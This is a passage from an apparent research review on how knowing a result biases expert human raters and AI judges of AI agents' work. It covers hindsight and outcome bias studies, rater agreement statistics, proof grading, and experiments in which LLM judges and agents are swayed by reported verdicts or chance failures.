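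RAFT concerns people recalling their own earlier judgments, but a rater of AI work usually hasn't made one. In *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, Blank and Nestler treat RAFT as a model of memory and use a separate theory, based on causal explanations, for how people judge in hindsight how probable something was. *Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players* (2013) supports this distinction. Players who knew more about poker showed less bias when recalling their own earlier judgments, but poker knowledge made no difference when players who knew the outcome had to judge as if they didn't, a task closer to a rater's.

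The idea of filling gaps may still apply loosely to raters. A programmer who can't tell whether an edit handles empty files may infer from a failed test that it doesn't, while one who can read the code doesn't need to. But RAFT doesn't rule out either programmer marking the work down simply because it failed, as people did with bets on a fair roulette wheel.

### When knowledge makes the bias worse

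Knoll and Arkes ran three experiments on whether expertise can increase hindsight bias, separating tested knowledge from the feeling of being an expert. In the first, participants read an essay about either baseball or dogs, then all answered questions about the baseball essay. Some of those who had read it had to answer as if they hadn't. A quiz on baseball rules and terms measured each participant's knowledge of the sport. Among those asked to ignore the essay, the more they knew about baseball, the worse they were at answering as if they had never seen it.

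One possible reason is that baseball fans took in more of the essay and so had more to ignore. They may also have found it harder to distinguish the essay's information from what they already knew. Either problem could affect an expert reading an agent's transcript with the test results at the top, since she will understand at once what a failed test implies about the code.

In the second experiment, participants ranked five topics by how expert they felt in each, then rated how strongly they felt they knew the answers to questions on those topics. One group then answered the questions. Another group saw the answers and estimated the chance that they would have known them. This second group overestimated that chance more on the topics they ranked higher, where their feeling of knowing was also stronger.

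People usually know most about the topics they rank highest, so this experiment can't fully separate the feeling of knowing from actual knowledge. In the third experiment, Knoll and Arkes tried to change only people's perception of their own expertise, and found no effect on hindsight bias. They concluded that expertise worsens the bias only when it brings a feeling of knowing, which probably has to develop naturally. That is plausible, but the manipulation didn't change the feeling of knowing, so the experiment can't show what would happen if only that feeling changed.

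In the poker study, by contrast, players who rated themselves more expert showed less hindsight bias. The results may differ because Knoll and Arkes asked people whether they would have known an answer, which gives them a reason to flatter themselves. A rater judging someone else's work has less reason to do that. Knoll and Arkes's results are grounds for caution about raters who say that any competent programmer would have seen the bug coming, but they don't show that experts rate less fairly.

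Confidence is still a poor guide to which experts to trust. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning found that experts were less overconfident overall than nonexperts, but at least as confident in their wrong answers. An expert who is sure of a mistaken first reading should reconsider it when a test fails, and sticking to it anyway is not good judgment.

### How a causal story makes a result seem inevitable

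Roese and Vohs offer an explanation of hindsight bias that is more relevant to people who made no prediction. People who learn a result look for a story that explains it, and the more coherent the story, the more inevitable the result seems. Even a surprising result can seem inevitable once someone finds a good explanation.

These stories tend to be too simple. People can accept that many causes might combine to produce many different future outcomes, but in hindsight they trace the one outcome that occurred to one or a few causes, which leaves little room for chance. They may also stop at the first cause they find, which is often something a person did. When an agent's run fails, a rater may settle on an obvious cause, such as the skipped check, and not ask whether the test was unreliable or whether the check would have caught the fault.

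People also tend to show more hindsight bias when a result is easy to explain. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, participants wrote either two or ten explanations of what had happened. Those who wrote two showed more bias, apparently because they took the ease of the task as a sign that the result had been predictable. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led participants to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Vivid presentation can also increase the bias. In an experiment on traffic accidents, a computer animation more than doubled it compared with text and diagrams.

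Experts probably build such stories more easily. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe expert knowledge as cause-and-effect structures. Expert firefighters, for instance, think about what caused a fire and what it may do next, while novices pay more attention to its color and heat. An experienced programmer could likewise take seconds to connect a skipped check, a careless edit and a failed test that a novice would see as unrelated log entries.

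Roese and Vohs report a suggestion that this ease could increase experts' hindsight bias, but they cite no direct test of it. The physicians who found more faults in the same reasoning after a bad outcome behaved as the theory predicts, but there were no novices for comparison, so we can't tell whether their knowledge made the bias worse. The same knowledge should also help an expert think of other ways the run could have ended.

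Asking experts to use their knowledge in this second way seems to help. In one study, physicians who knew the correct diagnosis gave a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true, and this reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may conclude that nothing else could have happened.

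### The conditions for expertise to help

Researchers have suggested several conditions under which expertise should protect people's judgment. They have tested some much more thoroughly than others, and rarely on outcome bias itself:

| Condition | State of the evidence | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| The work is clearly good or clearly bad | Tested with physicians | Results moved ratings most when the care was middling, and not reliably when it was excellent |
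| Explicit standards | Partly tested, mixed | Judges' probable-cause rulings stayed steady, but obstetricians' readings under a guideline did not |
| Practice in the exact task | Partly tested | Knowing about a suicide changed forensic psychiatrists' risk ratings less than general psychiatrists' |
| Prompt, clear feedback on one's own judgments | Proposed for raters | Expert batters, who saw where each ball landed, recalled their predictions better than novices |
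| Outside scrutiny | Proposed | None that isolates it |

The finding about clear-cut work has more to do with the work than the rater, and teams need experts least for such work. But whether work is borderline depends partly on the rater. A novice may think two database designs are equally defensible when an experienced engineer can see that one will lose data. If expertise makes uncertain cases clear, it should reduce outcome bias in those cases but do little in cases where experts also disagree.

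#### Feedback on the right judgment

Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise protects people from hindsight bias only in fields with clear and frequent feedback. They base this largely on research into overconfidence. Weather forecasters, for example, learn within a day whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. People in general are right only about 70% of the time when they are 90% sure.

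This doesn't fully hold for outcome bias. Roese and Vohs list accounting among the fields with good feedback and judges among the experts who get little. Yet outcomes clearly influenced the audit supervisors' ratings and made little difference to the judges' rulings on police searches.

Expertise may help in some tasks and fail in others because each kind of feedback improves only the judgment it is about. An auditor may learn whether the accounts were wrong, but nobody tells her whether she rated a junior colleague fairly. Similarly, someone rating an AI agent can learn from a failed test that the agent's edit didn't work, but not whether she judged its reasoning correctly. Seeing thousands of results could even strengthen the habit of judging by them. Useful feedback for a rater would have to concern her own ratings, for example by showing how often an agent succeeded when it restarted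 from the step she called reckless.

Feedback helps only if there is something to learn. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can become good at valuing a company but not at predicting changes in its share price, which are close to random. Similarly, a rater can learn to recognize a sensible step, but not to predict which sensible steps will turn out badly by chance.

#### Practice in the exact task

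Skill transfers poorly even between tasks that look alike. Chess masters can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look, but they do no better than novices when the pieces are placed at random. Larrick and Feiler treat this narrowness as one of the main findings about expertise. It suggests that years of writing software may do little to help someone judge another programmer's decision after seeing how it turned out.

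Both comparisons of forensic specialists with other people fit this idea, but the groups may have differed in more than practice. A proper test would take people from one profession, train a randomly chosen half to evaluate decisions with known results, and compare how much outcomes affected each group's judgments.

Long practice without good feedback may not be enough either. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. This information was irrelevant context, not the result of a decision, but it influenced experts at a task they had practiced. In real cases, examiners often cannot find out for certain who left a print, so they may rarely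 discover their mistakes.

#### Standards and scrutiny

Explicit standards might help raters by defining what counts, but they also have drawbacks. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible features, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, presumably because it interrupted a routine that already drew their attention to the right features. A detailed checklist could therefore help an inexperienced rater but make an expert less accurate. Rules about which evidence counts, like those that judges apply to searches, interfere less with how an expert reads the work.

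Scrutiny is a plausible explanation because forensic specialists may have to defend their opinions in court, where a lawyer can ask what the evidence showed at the time. Larrick and Feiler also cite research in which people overestimated their own performance when they expected no feedback and were more modest when they expected immediate, accurate feedback. But the effect of scrutiny depends largely on who does it. If a rater expects to defend a score to a manager who also knows that the run failed, the safest choice is a low score, just as a coach may change his line-up after an unlucky defeat to satisfy the fans.

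### The bias blind spot

Experts who know about outcome bias may believe that this knowledge protects them. People tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues developed a way to measure it. Only one of the 661 people they surveyed claimed to be more biased than average, according to JBHE's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015). Morewedge adds that the blind spot was unrelated to intelligence or to people's actual ability to make unbiased judgments.

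Specialists in evaluation also have trouble seeing their own bias. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, an article on forensic assessment, cites surveys in which evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and named willpower and introspection as remedies. The American Bar Association describes researcher Itiel Dror's list of common fallacies among experts, which includes the belief that people who know about a bias can overcome it by willpower.

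This casts some doubt on the idea that the forensic professionals in Weber and colleagues' study reacted less to the result because more of them knew about cognitive bias. Knowing about a bias may still help if it leads people to change how they work, for instance by writing down their view before seeing the result.

A rater's assurance that they ignored the outcome is therefore weak evidence that they did. Baron and Hershey found that some students wrongly believed they had ignored it.

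## What is known about human raters of AI output

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which expert raters judged the same AI work paired with randomly assigned results, so all the evidence on outcome bias among the programmers, mathematicians and physicians who rate AI output seems to be indirect. In the closest experiment, by van Sassen and colleagues, supervisors rated human residents rather than AI, and scored identical reasoning about a point lower when the patient did badly.

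Other experiments have varied something besides the outcome. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports an experiment in which physicians and laypeople judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI tool's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The patient came to harm in every version, so the study can't show how much the harm affected their judgments. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment on literary style in which people chose the AI's text 47.8% of the time when the author labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. Author labels can evidently change how people rate a text, but they don't tell raters how a decision turned out.

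Raters' beliefs about an AI system also affect their evaluations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. In a human study for *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed which behavior they preferred. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take two routes, and the quicker one leaves it near a cliff. A rater should prefer the quicker route only if the trained agent will be able to continue safely from there. Learning that a run failed could therefore give a rater a good reason to change her preference, by showing that the agent is less capable than she thought.

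A direct test would give experts and non-experts the same transcripts, each with a reported success, a reported failure or no result, and compare how much the reported result changed each group's ratings. Researchers would also need to ask what the raters believed about the agent. The test would require many experts. Suppose a failure lowers non-experts' ratings by one point on a seven-point scale and experts' ratings by half a point, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each person rated one transcript, researchers would need about 560 experts, and as many non-experts, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if each person rated several transcripts.

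### What experts add

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) and language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote the support, so this is not strictly a study of AI output, but raters could answer the same questions about a chatbot's replies.

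The ratings covered 21 questions, such as whether the supporter gave unwanted advice. Two experts typically agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.58 (the weighting gives partial credit for near misses). Agreement with the experts' median rating was only 0.33 for the crowd, but 0.60 for one of the language models. The model's score doesn't show that it is more consistent than an expert, because it was compared with the median of three experts, which is more stable than any one expert's rating.

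The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the other person's feelings or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. An hour of training did not bring one group of crowdworkers up to the experts' level, and averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap either.

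But on six of nine questions about how supported someone would feel, the crowd's ratings agreed more closely with those of the people who had asked for support than the experts' ratings did (0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the crowd and the people seeking support inflated their ratings out of politeness. They may be right, but the result is still a reason not to assume that experts know best how an answer affected its user.

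Experts also disagree more than the usual statistics suggest. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Human reviewers had written some of the criticisms and AI systems the rest. Two scientists independently rated 908 of them, going on to significance and evidence only if a criticism passed the earlier questions:

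| Judgment | Criticisms rated twice | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 |

Agreement on correctness is high as a percentage but low as a kappa because the scientists approved of most criticisms. Two people who each approved 89% of them at random would agree about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and is 0.82 for correctness.

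Both figures are accurate, but the rare disapprovals matter most to someone hiring raters to catch mistakes. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time, by a rough calculation from the published figures that assumes the two were equally strict.

### Why agreement does not rule out a shared bias

Agreement statistics measure how much raters differ from each other, so they don't detect a bias that every rater shares. If all raters take a point off after a reported failure, they can agree and still be wrong, like the radiologists who reached a consensus about cancers they already knew had appeared.

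All the papers in the study by Kim and colleagues had been published in prestigious journals. If the scientists had this in mind, they may all have taken criticisms of those papers less seriously than they would have before publication. The ratings could not reveal this effect, because every paper had the same outcome and two scientists with the same bias would still have agreed with each other.

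Outcome bias can raise agreement between raters when results differ from one piece of work to the next. If two raters stop reading transcripts and call an agent's reasoning sound when its tests passed and unsound when they failed, their kappa would be 1, though neither has judged any reasoning. A project that keeps only the raters who agree most with their colleagues could therefore favor those who rely most on results.

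Researchers can remove some of the influences that raters share by withholding information from them. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or social scientists with PhD-level training rated 280 runs of an AI research system without knowing which version had produced each one. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.67. Expectations about a particular version can't explain that agreement, though the raters could still have shared other biases.

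### When raters cannot check the answer themselves

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied raters who knew little about the subject. They paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

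Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find objections to an answer as support for it. One wrote of a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Final accuracy was 74%, or 73% among participants who also received research advice from GPT-4, about what they would have achieved by accepting every answer without research.

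Finding no objection to an answer is some evidence that it is right, so a participant who became more confident was not necessarily unreasonable. But good research should lower confidence in wrong answers on average, because it should turn up more evidence against them than for them. The rise in confidence in wrong answers therefore suggests confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. However, participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. Also, only 12 of its answers were wrong, and these may have been on questions where online sources are misleading.

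These participants had seen an answer that was probably right rather than a known result, so the study does not measure outcome bias. But a rater who sees a failed test before reading the transcript could make a similar mistake by looking for faults and treating each one as confirmation.

Recchia and colleagues note that experts might do better because they would find the answers easier to check. The evidence from people who used AI advice to make their own decisions is mixed. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), wrong recommendations misled every group, but participants who knew the most about mathematics and machine learning resisted them better than most others. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that seeing a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people required, and that experts were as susceptible as novices. In a study of 257 medical students by Khanna, Wang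 and colleagues (2025), explanations from an AI system raised diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the system was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

Experts can also give results too little weight. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from patients' results that contradicted an AI system's classification. According to DHInsights, patients in one experiment recovered just as often without the treatment as with it, and the physicians did not notice. They seemed no better at spotting the system's errors than laypeople in an earlier study, although comparing separate studies is less reliable than testing both groups together. A programmer who has read an agent's confident summary of its work might likewise explain away a failed test.

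### Why an expert's advantage shrinks as models improve

Earlier research was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, which suggested that even simple conversation could help people supervise it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that participants may have succeeded partly through a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one, and they did best when they sent none.

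Cross-examination may still be useful despite this pattern, since people probably asked more when the question was harder. The pattern was also absent from a test about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, where prior knowledge would have helped little. But the simple strategy would produce the same kind of success without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning.

Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions that few of them could answer unaided. Those who chatted freely with a language model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Another group first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and was right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

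If a rater answers what she knows and accepts the model's answer otherwise, the benefit of having her is easy to calculate:

gain over the model alone = share of questions she knows × share of those that the model gets wrong

Suppose a novice knows 10% of the answers and an expert knows 60%, and the model's mistakes are spread evenly across the questions:

| Rater | Gain when the model is wrong on 25% | Gain when the model is wrong on 5% |
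|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Expert | 15 points | 3 points |

Hiring the expert instead of the novice adds 12.5 points with the weaker model but only 2.5 with the stronger one, even though the expert's knowledge hasn't changed. The expert's advantage could shrink faster in practice, because a new model may first learn the facts that experts already know. In a longer version of their paper from 2025, Recchia and colleagues say the advantage of human knowledge "diminishes as models continue to scale in capability."

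The main study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Bowman's experiments are older. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the reasoning about shrinking gains probably applies more strongly now.

Stronger models also change how much a result should influence an expert. If their work is so hard to follow that she is no surer of it than a layperson, a failed test should lower her confidence as much as a layperson's. More of the outcome's effect on her rating would then be justified, but she would also be less able to tell from her own knowledge whether she had overreacted.

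An expert who can't answer a question may still notice a suspicious step or know which test would expose a mistake. The formula leaves out these skills, which will matter more as fewer experts can answer the questions themselves.

### Datasets that showed raters the answer

Some of the best-known human ratings of AI reasoning come from people who could see the correct answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, hired annotators to check a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the entry test. The annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

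One of the problems shows why the reasoning needs checking even when the answer is right. A man wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model added these up to 55 instead of 65 and subtracted 55 from 120 to get 65. It then treated this 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracted it from 120, so the two mistakes canceled out and it gave the correct number left to sell, 55.

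Annotators agreed much less about solutions that reached the right answer. Their kappa for locating the first mistake was 0.915 in the training data, which came from problems the model usually got wrong. Their kappa for judging whether a whole solution was sound was 0.34 when every final answer was correct. For one of the best systems, at least one of two annotators found a mistake in 6.8% of these solutions, but both found one in 0.0%.

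Uesato and colleagues explain the drop by saying that wrong answers often come from a fairly obvious mistake, while mistakes behind right answers can be subtle. The two kappas also measure agreement on different tasks, and kappa tends to be low when mistakes are rare, so the true difference may be smaller than it looks. Knowing that the answer was right may also have made some annotators more lenient, but the study can't test this because all of them had the reference solution.

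The labelers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* knew the correct final answers. The researchers deliberately chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, so only about 14% of the solutions in the whole dataset ended correctly. A labeler therefore usually knew that there was a mistake to find.

In mathematics, if the official answer is right, a solution that reaches a different one must contain at least one mistake. But the wrong answer doesn't show where the mistake is, and a labeler who is certain that one exists may blame an unusual but valid step. In the main phase of the project, labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative, so a labeler who wrongly marked an earlier step would have left the real mistake unlabeled.

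Hindsight can also affect how experts assess their own errors. GPQA, introduced in 2023, is a test of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. The experts' score rises to 74% after an adjustment for problems they identified in retrospect.

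The 31-point gap between the groups is good evidence of how much domain expertise helps people who have to find an answer themselves. The extra nine points are harder to interpret. Some of the problems were probably real, but an expert who has learned the right answer may also find it easy to believe she only slipped, or that the question was unfair. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) raises a similar concern about experts who review an AI system's errors, since hindsight may convince them they would never have made the same mistake.

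### How experts grade AI proofs now

In newer projects, a language model may label the steps. *Step-KTO* (2025) gives a model the correct solution as a reference and prompts it to label each step of another solution positive or negative, so the labeler is still exposed to the answer when a model replaces the human.

People still grade whole proofs, partly because AI judges are less reliable at it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls human experts the gold standard and bases its main results on their grades, although it also presents an automatic grader. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts scored 435 AI solutions to competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7, and an AI judge with reference solutions and marking schemes differed from them by an average of 0.93 points. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), an improved AI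 grading system agreed with human evaluation on code from research-level mathematics 63.3% of the time, up from 54.2%.

According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), the human graders follow the argument from its assumptions to its conclusion and take off many points for a break in the reasoning, while AI judges often give credit for coherent mathematics that has nothing to do with the problem.

Experts are especially valuable for rating AI output because a correct final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents models that often reached correct answers to olympiad problems through flawed reasoning. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a single false claim can ruin a proof even if every later step follows from it, and that the error may not be apparent on the surface.

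Proof graders face a form of outcome bias when the theorem is already known, because they know the conclusion is true before they start reading. A grader may then see a gap in the argument as a detail the model left out, when she would see the same gap as a serious error in a proof of a doubtful statement. Expertise could reduce this bias or worsen it. A mathematician is more likely to notice the gap, but she can also fill it in herself and give the model credit for her own reasoning.

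Clear rules can limit how much credit a grader gives for unjustified steps. The grading instructions in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) allow small slips that are easy to fix, but fail a proof that calls a step trivial when it isn't obvious. A grader who follows them has to check whether the model justified the step, even if the step is true.

Some projects also control the order in which raters see information. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), annotators had to write down the error in a student's solution before they saw an AI system's description of it, so that the description could not influence their first reading. To guard against outcome bias in the same way, raters would have to write their assessment before seeing the correct answer or the test results.

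## Whether AI judges are less swayed by results

Experiments from 2026 show that results influence many language models' judgments too, so replacing human raters with an AI judge may not avoid outcome bias. An AI judge has no career to protect and normally starts each session without any memory of earlier transcripts, but language models learn from human writing, which is full of people judging decisions by how they turned out.

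### The same judge with and without the verdict

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents programs that each had a bug. Each agent had to write a test that would fail because of the bug and pass once someone fixed it. The agents made 1,255 attempts at 158 such tasks.

Until the bug is fixed, a developer can run the new test only on the faulty program, and the result is an incomplete guide to the test's quality. In 722 attempts the test ran and failed, as it should, but only 208 of these tests proved useful when Yan and colleagues tried them on the repaired program. Most of the others had failed for reasons unrelated to the bug. The 533 attempts in which the test did not run and fail produced no useful tests.

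An AI judge, Qwen3 32B, rated the quality of the agent's work in every transcript four times, each time with different information. It was never asked to predict whether the test would be useful. Yan and colleagues used a statistic called AUC to measure how well its ratings picked out the useful tests. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attempt with a useful test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen attempt without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

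| What the judge saw | AUC | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.728 | |
| Transcript and the verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (0.061 to 0.149) |
| Transcript and the correct repair | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to 0.043) |
| Transcript without the tools' output | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to 0.050) |

Only the verdict made a clear difference, and it may have done so without helping the judge read the transcripts better. Every useful test was among the 722 that ran and failed, so the verdict alone could rule out the other 533 attempts. These counts imply that a rule that ignored the transcripts and gave 1 to every test that ran and failed and 0 to everything else would have an AUC of about 0.75. Yan and colleagues got 0.668 from the verdict alone with a stricter method that made predictions for collections of code it had not seen.

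They also measured how much the ratings would add for someone who already knew the verdict and the cost of the run. The blinded judge's ratings raised the AUC by 0.050, and the informed judge's raised it by 0.056. The informed judge's large advantage almost vanished, as expected if it was mostly repeating the verdict.

The verdicts were all true, so the study can't show how much of their influence on the ratings was bias. Ratings made with knowledge of the verdict were better predictions, just as obstetricians' readings of a heart trace matched the baby's condition better once they knew the blood test result. But a process rating is supposed to provide information beyond the verdict itself.

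The blinded ratings added some information to the verdict and the cost. Among the tests that ran and failed, 42.0% of those with higher ratings were useful, compared with 17.2% of the rest. Ratings from four smaller judges did not clearly add anything, so the benefit depends on the model. It may also depend on the code, since 91% of the useful tests came from two of the seven collections. All these judges were much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

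Showing the judge the correct repair did no clear harm here, but reference answers can mislead judges in other ways. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on ordinary pairs of answers and on pairs with the weaker answer rewritten to exploit reliance on a reference. Seeing the reference made one judge, DeepSeek-V3, 4.74 points more accurate on the ordinary pairs but 1.66 points less accurate on the rewritten ones. Judges also tended to penalize valid solutions that differed from the reference.

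### Lessons from bad luck

Some AI agents write lessons from their past runs and read them before the next run. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a chance failure can distort those lessons, using 11 models and 256 invented tasks such as sending invoices. Each task offered two tools that did the same job. In the log, the better tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

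In the main test, an agent had chosen the better tool, but the tool had failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the previous run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

One failure should hardly affect the choice between the two tools. In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

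The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had the lesson from the failed run and 0.4% of the time when they had an irrelevant note instead, even though they saw the same log and the same failure in both cases. Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool most often, in 39.1% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it in this comparison. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance."

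Some of these choices may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, where a model could infer that the better tool might still be broken, the effect was 18.1 points. The smaller figure is the safer estimate of error alone.

Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The difference may arise because the instructions for writing a lesson depended on the result, though Nakayashiki did not test this. After a failure, the model had to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something was wrong with the decision. Projects that ask human annotators for the decisive error only in failed runs make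 the same assumption.

Nakayashiki tried two remedies:

| Instruction for writing the lesson | Worse tool chosen, all 11 models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.6% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Original, plus a note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Same neutral instruction after success or failure, with the option of changing nothing | 3.1% | 0.4% | 15.2% |

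Both remedies helped on average, but neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. The neutral instruction changed two things, so the study can't show which one mattered. None of the failures was a sign of a lasting fault, so the remedies might stop a model from learning when a tool really has broken.

This is indirect evidence about AI judges, because choosing a tool differs from rating someone's work. But a lesson is a written evaluation of a decision, and the result here was independent of the decision's quality, unlike the verdicts in Yan and colleagues' study.

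### Legal and medical cases

Earlier language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people in a 2024 replication of Kneer and Skoczeń's work on legal responsibility, which Nakayashiki cites. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date. Their answers varied less than people's, which makes an effect look larger when researchers measure it in standard deviations. Seeing both endings of the story, which had helped people, removed most of the differences for GPT-4 but made most of them larger for Llama 2.

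More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura et al., 2026) found that language models' judgments shifted when the models were given a patient's complete timeline. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) describes these shifts as consistent with hindsight.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports a similar problem in AI systems that make clinical decisions. When the systems had the complete record, 28% of the faults found in their decisions (1,622 of 5,700) were claims that the evidence available at the time did not support. When they received the record step by step, 15% of the faults (627 of 4,321) were of this kind.

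Each piece of evidence in that study had a random four-character code, so a system that cited the code of evidence not yet released had certainly used later information. Teams could adapt this method to AI judges by requiring them to cite the part of the transcript that supports each criticism. A criticism of step 5 that relies on an error message from step 40 would then be easy to spot.

### What the judge sees and what it has to answer

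Some AI judges see only the user's request and the agent's final reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested what such a judge misses by copying correct runs of a customer-service agent and adding one fault to each copy. In some copies, for example, the agent refunded the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible, and the customer received the same reply as in the correct run.

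For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the request and reply were the same in both. When the same model was given every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

How well the judge told faulty runs from correct ones also depended on what it was asked to assess. In a later test, it again saw every step but had to assess only the reply. The difference between how often it flagged faulty and correct runs was then 69 percentage points, compared with 100 when it had to check each step. However, when the judge checked the steps, it rarely noticed false promises the agent had added to its reply.

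Later events can still help a judge understand an earlier step. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models score actions in simulated household tasks, such as heating a mug and then putting it on a table. The models gave useful actions more credit when they could see the rest of the run, even without a label showing whether the run had succeeded.

One of the models, JEV, scored actions from 0 to 1. When asked whether an action had helped, it scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the task would succeed, it scored them only 0.05 higher, because a judge that can see the whole run has the same answer for every action in it.

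A small model trained with JEV's answers to the first question, in addition to the usual rewards for success, completed 82.9% of the tasks. It completed 72.8% with the rewards alone and 69.3% with JEV's answers to the second question. Asking whether an action helped is therefore a good way to teach an agent which steps matter, but it is less suitable for judging whether a step was reasonable, because a reckless edit that happens to pass its tests still counts as helpful.

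### Blinding models and combining them with people

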